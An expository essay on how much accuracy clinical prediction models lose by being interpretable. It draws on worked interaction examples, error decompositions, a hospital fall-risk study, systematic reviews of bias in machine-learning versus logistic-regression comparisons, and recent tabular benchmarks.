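In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) analyse how requiring a readable model affects accuracy, without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has judged some of the models in a large class to be readable, and that the analyst must choose one of those. The best readable model cannot be more accurate than the best model in the whole class, because the class includes every readable model. With unlimited data, then, requiring readability can lower accuracy or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

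### What an additive model misses

Suppose that two yes/no findings, A and B, are independent and that each occurs in half of all patients. The risk of death is 10% for patients with both findings or neither, and 30% for patients with exactly one. For example, A could be a disease and B a drug that cures it but harms people who don't have it. In 400 patients, the numbers would be:

| Findings | Patients | Deaths | Risk |
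|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| A only | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| B only | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Both | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Of the 200 patients with A, 40 died, and so did 40 of the 200 without it. The same is true of B, so neither finding alone predicts death. A logistic regression without an interaction term, or a GAM with only one curve per input, predicts a 20% risk of death for every patient and has an AUROC of 0.50, however many patients it is trained on.

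A model that accounts for the combination predicts a 10% or 30% risk of death for each patient. Pairing each of the 80 patients who died with each of the 320 who survived gives 80 × 320 = 25,600 pairs. The model ranks 60 × 180 = 10,800 of these pairs correctly and ties on 12,000, each counted as half, so its AUROC is (10,800 + 6,000) / 25,600, or about 0.66.

One two-input term closes this gap completely:

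$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-2.20+1.35A+1.35B-2.70AB$$

A reader can check that term equally well on a heat map with four cells, a points card with an item for "exactly one of A and B", or a tree with four leaves. But the analyst has to find the pair first, and the Boston table's 49 columns contain 1,176 pairs. CART can easily miss this pair because splitting on A or B alone does not reduce the error.

Most interactions are less extreme than this. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) gives a six-cell table in which raising one input adds 20 to the prediction at two levels of another input and 60 at the third. If the cells are equally common, the best additive fit adds 33 at every level and still explains 77% of the variation between cells.

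The gap returns when three or more inputs interact. Suppose a third independent finding, C, is also present in half of all patients, and the risk is 30% for patients with an odd number of findings and 10% for the rest. Every combination of A and B then has a risk of 20%, because half of the patients in it have C, and the same is true of the other two pairs. A model with terms for all three pairs therefore has an AUROC of 0.50, while a model that uses the three findings together reaches 0.66. A table of eight cells could show this pattern, but a similar pattern in ten findings would need 1,024 cells.

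According to *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025), designers of additive models usually stop at pairs of columns because the number of possible terms grows exponentially and larger terms are hard to read. The 49 columns, for example, contain 18,424 groups of three.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) measured the effect of larger feature groups on bicycle-rental data, using GAMs whose terms are small neural networks. Accuracy rose from 0.916 with pairs to 0.918 with groups of three and 0.930 with groups of four. Computing a guaranteed explanation of one prediction took an average of four minutes with pairs and fifteen with groups of three. With groups of four, the computation finished within an hour for only 32% of predictions.

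How often clinical tables contain such strong interactions is an empirical question. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) accepts that GAMs lose performance when high-order interactions dominate, but points out that columns in a table have no natural order or neighbours. A model can therefore often do well by treating columns separately, which does not work for the pixels of an image or the words of a note.

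### Why a restriction can also help

An analyst never knows the true risks and has to estimate them from a limited number of patients. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split a model's error into two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the class could achieve. The estimation error is the extra error that comes from having to pick a model using limited data. Let $R^*$ stand for the first part and $E$ for the second, with $H$ for the whole class and $I$ for its interpretable members. The accuracy price, measured as extra error, is then

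$$\text{price}=(R^*_I-R^*_H)-(E_H-E_I)$$

The first bracket is never negative. The second is often positive when there are few patients, because a more flexible class can fit more chance patterns. If the second bracket is larger than the first, the interpretable model predicts better. As the number of patients grows, both estimation errors shrink towards zero and only the first bracket remains. Rudin's argument about noisy outcomes concerns the case where the first bracket is already small.

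In the example with two findings, leaving out the interaction makes every prediction wrong by ten percentage points, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected Brier score. Estimating one extra term from $n$ patients adds about $0.15/n$, where 0.15 is the average variance of the outcome among patients with the same findings. If the analyst already knows which pair of findings interacts, including the term therefore lowers the expected score once there are more than about 15 patients.

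An analyst with 49 findings who doesn't know which pair matters might include all 1,176 pairs. Estimating them adds $1{,}176\times0.15/n$ to the Brier score, so the larger model needs about 17,600 patients to match the additive model. With 5,000 patients, its Brier score would be about 0.025 worse. If the interaction were weaker, with risks of 18% and 22%, it would need about 470,000 patients to match.

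These figures are for an unpenalised linear model with independent findings, each present in half the patients. Boosted trees and EBMs need far fewer patients because penalties and early stopping limit how much chance variation they fit. An EBM also keeps only a few pairs, which further reduces the number of patients it needs.

Some of the interactions that a flexible model learns are noise. Gao and Sun check for this by training two models on separate data and keeping only the interactions that appear in both. On French motor insurance data, the second model reproduced 78% of the first model's strongest interaction, between vehicle age and brand, but only 3% of its fifth strongest, between vehicle age and region. On two credit data sets, their method kept few interactions, and adding these to an additive model changed its performance little or improved it slightly.

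A simple model had the advantage in a small surgical study, *Construction and clinical validation of a machine learning-based risk prediction model*, which predicted poor wound healing after anorectal surgery. Only 55 patients had this outcome. Gradient boosting had a higher AUROC than logistic regression on the training patients (0.925 versus 0.864), but logistic regression was the most stable model overall on validation data, which included patients from a later period. The paper suggests that boosting might do better with a larger sample, but the training result is weak evidence for this because it comes from the patients used to fit the models.

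*Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data* used 16 data sets to estimate how many patients each algorithm needed to come within 0.02 of the AUROC it reached on the full data. The median was 696 patients for logistic regression and 12,298 for neural networks. On one breast tumour data set, logistic regression needed 558 patients and XGBoost needed 19,668.

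These numbers show how soon a model stops improving, but not which model is more accurate at that point. Logistic regression may level off early because it has already learned everything that a linear model can. *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting 1-year major adverse cardiovascular events* reports that the validation accuracy of logistic regression rose only slightly with more patients, and likewise attributes this to the model having used up the signal in its inputs.

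Dziugaite and colleagues describe a further effect that favours the black box. If the larger class contains a model with almost no error, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so restricting the class to interpretable models reduces estimation error only slightly, even in moderate samples. Death and readmission are probably too noisy for this to apply.

The other effect is that requiring a model to be readable can make an accurate one harder to compute. One example is a rule that predicts an outcome if all the conditions on any one of three lists are met. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can always find an accurate rule of this form, even when one exists. A fast algorithm can find an equally accurate rule if the rule is allowed to take a much longer form that is harder to read. A measured accuracy gap may therefore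 mean that a good readable model exists but the search failed to find it.

### Hospital falls: a gap of 0.03

Nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals rate each patient's risk of falling every shift, using a points score with 18 yes/no items. Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, recalculated the points from about 34,000 admissions. They kept the score's format and its cut-offs of 6 and 13, allowed no negative points, and required more serious findings within a category, such as a higher age group, to score at least as much as milder ones. They then compared the result with XGBoost, using five-fold cross-validation:

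| Model | AUROC with the 18 items | AUROC with 22 more variables |
|---|---|---|
| Existing score | 0.86 | – |
| Recalculated score | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| XGBoost | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The gap was 0.03 with either set of inputs. The researchers did not report a systematic search for either model's settings. They chose XGBoost's settings (100 trees, a learning rate of 0.1 and no depth limit) through "preliminary exploration", so proper tuning might have widened the gap.

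However, the recalculated score is probably not the best interpretable model for these data. The researchers averaged each item over the patient's stay, so an item could have any value between 0 and 1, and a GAM could have fitted a curve to it. The paper gives no results for a GAM or an EBM. Some of the 0.03 may therefore come from the straight-line effects and the rules about points rather than from readability.

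The models predicted a risk label instead of actual falls, which occurred in fewer than 1% of admissions. The researchers labelled a patient high-risk if, for at least half of the stay, nurses used six or more intensive preventive measures in every three-day window, and low-risk if nurses used at most one. They left out nearly all of the roughly 13,000 admissions in between, which probably raised every model's AUROC. Of the 498 admissions with a fall, 108 had the low-risk label. Nurses rated the items and chose the preventive measures during the same days, so XGBoost may have been better at predicting what nurses do without being better at predicting who falls.

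Ganjkhanloo and colleagues consider their score more robust than XGBoost because the importance of each input changed less when they varied the definition of high risk. This greater stability of the explanation does not reduce the gap in accuracy.

### Explanation-derived predictors: a gap of 0.017

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, report an average AUROC across eight classification tables of 0.917 for black boxes, 0.900 for a GAM with smooth curves and 0.883 for a linear model. They attribute the gap between the black boxes and the GAM to interactions between features. Only three of the tables are medical, with 270 to 768 rows each, and the others include spam e-mails and wine ratings. The paper does not report the gap for the medical tables separately.

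Selbæk and Hammer used random search to tune a random forest, gradient boosting, a neural network and a support vector machine (another flexible classifier). The figure of 0.917 is the average of all four, so the best black box on each table probably did better. They mention no tuning for the GAM, and it had no two-input terms, so an EBM might have closed some of the gap.

Selbæk and Hammer mainly wanted to test post-hoc explanations. They turned the SHAP values of each black box into one curve per input, added up the curves, and used the sum to predict the outcome. This predictor had an AUROC of 0.895, almost as high as the GAM's. They argue that a hospital could therefore keep the more accurate black box and learn nearly as much from its explanations as from an interpretable model, and that this somewhat weakens Rudin's position.

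The SHAP curves scored 0.022 below the black box, so they leave out whatever made it more accurate. In the example with findings A and B, a black box that had learned the interaction perfectly would have a flat SHAP curve for each finding. For A, SHAP would add five percentage points in patients without B and subtract five in patients with B. These would cancel out, and a doctor looking at the curves would conclude that neither finding mattered.

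### What a gap means in patients

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients will have the outcome, and that staff can follow up 1,000 alarms. To convert an AUROC into a number of patients correctly flagged, one has to assume something about how the scores are distributed. A common assumption is that the scores of patients with and without the outcome form two bell curves of equal width. If the centres are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

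$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{share correctly flagged}=\Phi(d-t)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $t$ is the cut-off that produces exactly 1,000 alarms. The table shows the results for gaps of different sizes:

| AUROC, interpretable model | AUROC, black box | Correctly flagged, interpretable model | Correctly flagged, black box | Difference, to the nearest five |
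|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 383 | 414 | 30 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 383 | 430 | 45 |
| 0.900 | 0.917 | 562 | 601 | 40 |
| 0.91 | 0.94 | 584 | 662 | 80 |

A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 corresponds to between 3% and 8% of the patients who will have the outcome. A gap of 0.03 matters considerably more when both models are already accurate. Because the number of alarms is fixed, each additional patient correctly flagged also means one fewer false alarm.

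Real score distributions may differ from bell curves, and an AUROC gap can come mostly from cut-offs that a hospital doesn't use. The fall-risk study reports actual flagging rates for the existing score (AUROC 0.86) and the recalculated one (0.91). At the cut-off of 6, both flagged 95% of high-risk patients, but the existing score flagged 46% of low-risk patients and the recalculated one flagged 33%.

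At the cut-off of 13, the share of high-risk patients flagged rose from 29% to 34% according to the paper's text, but from 28% to 56% according to a table. The paper's estimate that the new score would protect 35 more high-risk patients a week relies on the larger increase, so it may be much too high.

### Whether accuracy should come first in medicine

If a black box correctly flags 45 more patients than the interpretable model, a hospital that chooses the interpretable one needs a good reason. The ethicist Alex John London made this argument in 2019, and *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* summarises it in a reply to him and others. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet certain why lithium stabilises mood. London argued that a treatment's effectiveness matters most to patients, and that predictions should be judged the same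 way. Less accurate models put patients at risk, so he called a blanket preference for simpler ones "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits outweigh that risk.

A supporter of this view can also defend the pneumonia network. A low predicted risk for asthmatic patients was correct under their usual care, and the mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who could stay at home. The supporter could then argue for testing each model for the specific decision it will inform. But a trial of the network might have harmed patients before it revealed the mistake, which an expert could see in the GAM beforehand.

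The reply contains three objections. The first is Rudin's, that interpretable models may lose little or no accuracy. The second is that accuracy alone does not improve patients' health, because somebody has to act on the prediction, and there is little evidence so far that even very accurate systems have improved outcomes. The third is that doctors may ignore a model they don't understand. In studies of "algorithm aversion", people often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This is more common among experts, after a visible mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque.

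These objections don't show that an interpretable model is better in any particular hospital, and the reply accepts that black boxes could bring substantial benefits. It also cites citizens' juries whose members valued interpretability less in health care than in other fields. Blackman's 2025 review of the debate finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

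To quantify the objection about doctors ignoring alarms, suppose they act on 90% of the alarms from an interpretable model with an AUROC of 0.80, which would reach about 345 of the 1,000 patients. They would have to act on at least 80% of the alarms from a black box with an AUROC of 0.83 to reach as many.

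## The case that most published comparisons cannot tell

Supporters and critics of interpretable models both cite measured gaps in accuracy. Many of the statisticians and epidemiologists who study how researchers build clinical prediction models distrust these measurements. They think a gap often reflects how researchers ran the study, such as which patients they tested the models on or how much care they took over each model. A study that finds no gap can be just as uninformative.

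Their best-known evidence comes from Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*. The reviewers searched for papers from January 2016 to August 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning for predicting a yes/no outcome from clinical data, and found 71. Of these, 58 reported usable AUROCs, giving 282 comparisons. Most of the studies were small. The medians were 1,250 patients, 19 candidate predictors and eight events per predictor. An event is a patient in the rarer outcome group, so a study with 19 predictors and eight events per predictor would have about 150 such patients.

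### Five signs of bias

The reviewers checked every comparison for five flaws. They rated a comparison low-risk only if all five were clearly absent, so a vague description was enough for a high-risk rating.

| Sign of bias | Example | Comparisons where it was present or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Researchers tune a model on the patients they later test it on | 119 (42%) |
| Continuous variables | The regression gets age in two groups, the other model gets age in years | 44 (16%) |
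| Variable selection | Researchers screen the variables before fitting the regression but not before fitting the forest | 39 (14%) |
| Candidate predictors | One model gets laboratory values that the other does not | 14 (5%) |
| Rare outcomes | Researchers rebalance the data for only one of the models | 5 (2%) |

Faulty validation can favour machine learning even when both models are validated the same way, because a flexible model gains more from being tested on patients in its training data. Boosting probably gained this way in the wound-healing study.

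Validation was unclear or possibly biased in 48 of the 71 studies (68%). In 27 of them, it was unclear which patients the researchers had used for tuning. Ten studies left at least one model unvalidated, five optimised a model on the test data, and three reported only their best machine-learning results. One paper gave logistic regression an AUROC of 0.52, a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 87%. These figures contradict each other. If 84% of patients with the outcome are above the cut-off and 87% of those without it are below, then at least 0.84 × 0.87 = 73% of pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without are ranked correctly, so the AUROC must be at least 0.73.

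### A gap of 0.34 or of nothing

The reviewers averaged the differences on a logit scale, because AUROC cannot go above 1 and a gain of 0.02 is a bigger achievement at 0.95 than at 0.75:

$$\text{logit}(\text{AUROC})=\ln\frac{\text{AUROC}}{1-\text{AUROC}}$$

A regression with an AUROC of 0.75 has a logit of ln 3, or 1.10. Adding 0.34 gives 1.44, which converts back to an AUROC of 0.81. The table converts all the results in this way, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

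| Comparisons | Number | Machine learning minus regression, logit scale | AUROC of machine learning if regression has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |

Machine learning therefore had a large average advantage in the flawed comparisons and none in the sounder ones. This is a good reason not to take published gaps at face value, but it does not show that the two kinds of model are equally accurate. The interval for the low-risk comparisons includes an average gain in AUROC from 0.75 to 0.78 and an equally plausible loss from 0.75 to 0.71. If a regression has an AUROC of 0.80, the upper limit corresponds to 0.83, a gap large enough to matter to patients. To rule out an average gain of even 0.01, the interval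 would have to be less than a third as wide, which would take about eleven times as many studies of the same kind.

The 0.34 is also hard to attribute because studies with poor validation may differ from the others in sample size, disease or choice of algorithm, any of which could contribute to the gap. Christodoulou and colleagues did not examine which features of a study made the difference, but they recommend doing so by changing one feature at a time on the same data sets. Hu (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, makes the same criticism of the review and adds that it compared only AUROC. The studies offered little else to compare, since 79% did not discuss calibration and only one assessed whether using the model would lead to better decisions.

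Tuning is one feature that could matter a great deal, because a model's settings can decide whether it wins or loses. The five signs cover tuning on the wrong patients, but not whether the researchers tuned at all. A comparison could count as low-risk even if the random forest ran on default settings. Christodoulou and colleagues recorded the tuning separately:

| Algorithm | Studies | Method unclear | Default settings | Tuned, with a clear method |
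|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised regression | 15 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Single tree | 30 | 21 | 5 | 4 |
| Random forest | 28 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Support vector machine | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Neural network | 26 | 18 | 4 | 4 |

For every algorithm, at least half of the studies left the tuning method unclear. Some did not report whether they had tuned the model, and others reported tuning it but did not explain how.

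### Weak black boxes and weak regressions

One objection to the review is that it tested poor black boxes. Thirty of the 71 studies used single decision trees, which did worse than the other machine-learning methods. Of the 26 that used neural networks, 22 had only one hidden layer. Only 16 used boosted trees, and tabular foundation models did not exist yet. The objection about trees is strong because a tree small enough to read is an interpretable model, so its poor results lower the machine-learning average but are not evidence about black boxes. One reply is that the other algorithms performed much like one another, so the result does not depend on one weak method.

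Another objection is that the data sets were too small, or had too few variables, for machine learning to have an advantage. In the seven studies with more than 100 predictors, the median difference in AUROC across 23 comparisons was −0.005, slightly in favour of regression. But all 23 were at high risk of bias, so they are weak evidence against the objection. A better reply is that most clinical data sets are like those in the review. Hu lists small to moderate samples, noisy measurements and few predictors as typical of clinical tables, and all three favour logistic regression. The review's result may therefore be roughly right for an ordinary hospital study but wrong for a database of several hundred thousand patients.

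The regressions were also at a disadvantage. Only seven studies (10%) examined whether a continuous predictor had a non-linear effect, 20 (28%) cut some or all continuous predictors into groups, and 63 (89%) did not mention interactions. Most of the black boxes were therefore compared with regressions that fitted straight lines or crude steps. If the black boxes could not clearly beat these, a regression with curves might do better still, which supports Rudin's position. The reviewers classed GAMs as traditional statistics and left them out of the comparisons. The review thus compares typical regressions with typical machine learning, but any accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model depends on the best model of each kind.

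Studies that use regression often ignore non-linear effects. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* (Ma, Dhiman and colleagues, 2023) examined 118 studies published in July 2020. A hundred (85%) did not report checking for non-linear effects or modelling them, and only ten of the 118 final models contained a non-linear term. Sixty-seven studies (57%) cut continuous predictors into groups, and 40 of those used only two groups. A model that divides age at 65 gives a 66-year-old the same points as a 90-year-old, but different points from a 64-year-old.

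Researchers may leave curves out because a curve has more parameters to estimate than a straight line. Studies that examined the shape of an effect had a median of 10.4 events per parameter, while the others had 3.6. Only nine of the 118 studies reported a sample-size calculation, and none of these allowed for curves. With so few events per parameter, curves could add more error than they remove, so it is hard to test either kind of model fairly in a small study.

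### Newer comparisons and the same problem

The most detailed recent review, *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (Shahzad, Khan and colleagues, 2026), covers models that predict live birth after in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Of the 48 studies it found, 20 gave AUROCs for both logistic regression and machine learning on the same data. In these, the best machine-learning model had a median lead of 0.028 over logistic regression. Pooling the 16 studies with enough information gave a lead of 0.33 on the logit scale (0.10 to 0.56), which would raise an AUROC of 0.75 by about 0.056. The logit-scale lead is almost exactly what Christodoulou and colleagues found for comparisons at high risk of bias.

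The reviewers attribute most of the larger gaps to weak designs, including tiny test sets, artificially balanced data and models tested on the same patients used to build them. They also point out that comparing the best of several tuned machine-learning models with one untuned regression "favours machine learning by design". Even if all the models were equally good, the highest of five machine-learning scores would usually beat the single regression score.

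However, their data do not show the gap disappearing in better studies. The lead was 0.055 in the 13 studies at high risk of bias and 0.059 (interval −0.030 to 0.125) in the other three. Three studies are too few to confirm or contradict the 2019 result. Only one of the 48 studies had a low risk of bias. It tested its models on couples treated in a later period, and for predictions made before treatment, its most flexible model reached 0.69, against 0.68 for a penalised regression.

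The choice of inputs had a much larger effect than the choice of model. A prediction made before treatment can use the woman's age but not the number of embryos transferred, which is not yet known. Models that predicted before treatment had a pooled AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.910 where the study did not state when the prediction would be made. Several teams used subsets of the same British register. One removed every field about egg retrieval and later steps, and got 0.794 with a neural network and 0.791 with logistic regression. Another called its random forest a pre-treatment model but gave it the number of embryos transferred, and reported 0.846. Two further teams reported 0.984 and 0.999. Shahzad and colleagues read these values as signs of faulty design, because doctors cannot explain a third to a half of infertility and early pregnancy loss.

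Judgements of bias are uncertain. Two members of the team rated all 48 studies again without seeing the first ratings, and their overall verdicts matched the originals for 59% and 68% of the studies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09 and 0.11, partly because nearly every study got the same verdict. The 2019 review used more concrete criteria, but its difference of 0.00 also depends on which comparisons the reviewers judged to be at low risk of bias.

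Reviews that average over different studies are even harder to interpret. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers models that predict which stroke patients will remain disabled even after surgeons reopen the blocked artery. Four regression models had a mean AUROC of 0.83, and 18 machine-learning models had a mean of 0.81. The highest value, 0.981, came from a study of 45 patients, and the lowest, 0.65, from one of 1,301. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events* (2025) also reports a higher figure for regression on validation data, 0.80 against 0.76 for complex models. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) reports the opposite order across many diseases, with logistic regression typically at 0.78 to 0.80 and gradient boosting at 0.83 to 0.87. It also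 notes that such figures cannot isolate the effect of the model, because the studies differ in their patients, inputs and validation methods.

Shahzad and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof lies with the complex model. *Large registries, rare outcomes and neutral/inconclusive machine learning results* (2026), a commentary on abdominal wall surgery, similarly recommends machine learning where its complexity brings a clear improvement. This rule is reasonable for a hospital that already values readability, but it does not follow from the evidence alone. If the comparisons cannot show which model is more accurate, they also cannot show that regression is accurate enough. Someone who shares London's concern about less accurate models could put the burden of proof on regression instead.

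### Whether studies have improved

Guidance for researchers has improved. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a prediction study should report, whether it uses regression or machine learning. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates the standard tool for judging the quality of such studies and their risk of bias. It calls a strict division between statistics and AI a false dichotomy, and notes that two decades of reviews have found most published models poor, including those based on machine learning.

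The studies themselves show less sign of improvement. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021) assessed 152 machine-learning studies from 2018 and 2019 and judged 87% of the analyses to be at high risk of bias. Of the models, 56% had too few events per predictor, and the researchers had handled overfitting improperly in 39%. In the IVF review of 2026, 40 of the 48 studies (83%) were at high risk. All 22 studies in *Risk prediction models for postoperative intra-abdominal infection* (2025) were also at high risk; 20 had too few events, and 14 cut continuous variables into groups. These reviews cover different fields and include some older studies, so they can't measure a trend precisely, but they show no sign of a large change.

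Reporting may be improving in places. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* (2026), a review of 30 studies of oesophageal cancer, found that the median study met 65% of the TRIPOD+AI items, though only 23% shared their code. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026) found that studies of models of COVID-19 outcomes met an average of 34% of checklist items, with 38% for regression and 28% for machine learning. The reviewers scored the machine-learning studies against a newer checklist than the regression studies, which may explain part of the difference. Twenty-eight of the 48 IVF studies reported calibration in some form, a larger share than in the 2019 review, but only four gave the calibration slope.

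Some recent studies do compare models carefully. One IVF study gave its models a shared tuning budget and tested the result at a second hospital. Combining models raised the AUROC by at most 0.006 over the best single model, whereas adding information from later stages of treatment raised it from 0.678 to 0.731. Hu argues from the wider literature that better data usually improves predictions more than a more complex model does. Hospitals still have to choose a model for the data they already have.

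## What comparisons on tabular clinical data have found

Two large clinical benchmarks from 2026 compared black boxes with logistic regression but included no generalized additive model (GAM). The accuracy gaps they found are therefore upper limits on how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model, because the best interpretable model for a dataset is at least as accurate as logistic regression. Other studies, most of them smaller or only partly clinical, suggest how much of the gap a GAM would close.

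### Logistic regression against boosted trees

*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, the benchmark by Pham and colleagues, has the more detailed results. It covers small public tables as well as the intensive-care databases MIMIC-IV and eICU, where the models predict infections acquired in hospital. Logistic regression and three gradient-boosting programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) each had 30 tuning trials per task. The table compares logistic regression with the best of the three on 13 tasks, ordered by size:

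| Task | Rows | Inputs | AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC, best boosted trees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid cancer recurrence | 383 | 16 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.006 |
| Liver disease | 583 | 11 | 0.757 | 0.741 | −0.016 |
| Glioma grade | 839 | 23 | 0.883 | 0.864 | −0.019 |
| Outcome of serious illness (SUPPORT2) | 9,105 | 46 | 0.836 | 0.846 | 0.010 |
| Urinary infection, MIMIC-IV | 24,145 | up to 500 | 0.649 | 0.659 | 0.010 |
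| Ventilator pneumonia, MIMIC-IV | 24,495 | up to 500 | 0.752 | 0.754 | 0.002 |
| Sepsis, MIMIC-IV | 35,885 | up to 500 | 0.886 | 0.914 | 0.028 |
| AIDS | 50,000 | 23 | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.006 |
| Diabetes admissions | 101,766 | 49 | 0.630 | 0.677 | 0.047 |
| Sepsis survival | 110,341 | 4 | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.000 |
| Sepsis, eICU | 120,442 | up to 500 | 0.940 | 0.983 | 0.043 |
| Urinary infection, eICU | 124,828 | up to 500 | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.015 |
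| COVID-19 treatment plan (several classes) | 318,438 | 18 | 0.727 | 0.784 | 0.057 |

The table leaves out a fourteenth task, on kidney patients, where boosting led by 0.177. That data set has only 76 rows. Nearly all the models' AUROCs on it are multiples of about 0.01 that would arise from a test set of eight patients, four with the outcome and four without. In such a test set, ranking one more pair correctly raises the AUROC by 0.06.

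The gap tends to grow with the number of patients. Logistic regression was clearly ahead on two of the three tasks with fewer than 1,000 rows. The median lead of boosting was 0.010 on tasks with 9,105 to 50,000 rows and 0.043 on tasks with more than 100,000. Dziugaite and colleagues' division of the error predicts this pattern. However, the 13 tasks also differ in disease, inputs and data quality, so size may not be the only cause.

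Even with many patients, a black box may not predict better than an interpretable model. Logistic regression and boosting tied on the sepsis-survival table, which has 110,341 rows but only four columns. Four inputs leave few curved relationships or interactions for a black box to find. The number of columns alone does not explain the gap, since boosting led by 0.057 on the COVID-19 table with 18 inputs but by only 0.002 on ventilator pneumonia with up to 500.

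The accuracy gap also has no clear relationship with how rare the outcome is. In eICU, the gap was smaller for urinary infection, which occurred in about one stay in 72, than for sepsis, which occurred in about one in 16. On both urinary-infection tasks, logistic regression was slightly more accurate than XGBoost and LightGBM, and only CatBoost was more accurate than logistic regression. A study that used XGBoost as its only black box would have reported a small advantage for the interpretable model. These differences are within the noise of the experiment, since the AUROC of logistic regression on the intensive-care tasks had a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.023 across three repeated runs.

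### What a gap of 0.043 involves

The clearest example of a large performance gap in a hospital database is sepsis in eICU, where the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.577 for logistic regression and 0.764 for XGBoost. This difference was much larger than the one in AUROC, so XGBoost was considerably better at ranking the highest-risk patients.

Suppose that staff can follow up as many alarms as there are patients with sepsis, and that the risk scores follow the two bell curves used earlier to convert AUROC into numbers of patients. Logistic regression would then correctly flag about 60% of the patients with sepsis, and XGBoost about 79%. In 10,000 stays, about 630 patients would have sepsis. XGBoost would correctly flag almost 120 more of them, so a hospital would need a very strong reason to choose logistic regression instead.

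XGBoost may partly be recognising sepsis that doctors had already begun to treat. Its inputs come from the first 12 hours in intensive care and include diagnoses and treatments, and the definition of the outcome also uses diagnosis codes and treatments. For MIMIC-IV, Pham and colleagues left 24 hours between the inputs and the period in which the infection had to begin, but they describe no such interval for eICU. Overlap between inputs and outcome was also a problem in the fall-risk study, where nurses supplied both.

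The other reason is that nobody fitted a GAM to these data. Some of XGBoost's advantage over logistic regression may come from simple curves, which a GAM could learn too. Comparing only logistic regression and boosting doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from curves and how much from interactions.

Among the tasks with a numerical outcome, the gap looks far larger on one, predicting the severity of Parkinson's disease. Linear regression, the counterpart of logistic regression for numerical outcomes, had a typical error of 0.413, and LightGBM had one of 0.092. But the 5,875 rows are repeated voice recordings of the same people, and Pham and colleagues describe splitting by patient only for the hospital databases. If recordings of one person were in both the training and the test set, a flexible model could identify that person from the recording and predict the severity given in the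 training data. On a heart-failure table with 299 patients, linear regression and LightGBM had the same error, 1.360.

On two tasks using records from Synthea, a program that generates medical histories from explicit rules, logistic regression reached AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.993, and XGBoost reached 0.999 on both. Scores this close to perfect leave almost no room for a gap between models, so comparisons on simulated patients can't replace comparisons on real ones.

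### A wider choice of black boxes

The accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes depends on which black box is used for comparison, and the best one is not always boosted trees. Pham and colleagues tested 14 existing black boxes, including eight neural networks and three foundation models. Using the best of the 14 on each task, instead of the best boosted trees, raises the median gap over the 13 tasks from 0.010 to 0.017. On ventilator pneumonia, the gap rises from 0.002 to 0.044 because a neural network called ExcelFormer scored 0.796.

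This larger figure probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model, since it compares the highest test score among 14 models with the score of a single logistic regression. A hospital couldn't know in advance which of the 14 to use. Five of them were less accurate than logistic regression on average across the five intensive-care tasks, including three neural networks designed for tables (TabNet, TabTransformer and a ResNet).

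The researchers' own method, AWARE, adds a further gain, and the median gap with it included is 0.025. On the sepsis-survival table, eight different models had AUROCs between 0.690 and 0.692, which suggests that they had used nearly all the information in the four columns. AWARE reached 0.711, which is hard to explain. Until another group reproduces this result, it is safer to measure the gap against the established methods.

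Pham and colleagues also ran experiments in which they changed one property of the data at a time, and measured the precision-recall area:

- **Number of patients.** They trained on samples of 1,000 to 50,000 patients. Foundation models led at about 1,000. Beyond about 10,000, other neural networks caught up with several of them or overtook them.
- **Number of inputs.** They added inputs from the most to the least important, going from 10 to 500. Most of the useful information was in the early ones. The best traditional model stayed fairly stable beyond 200 inputs, while some foundation models became less accurate.
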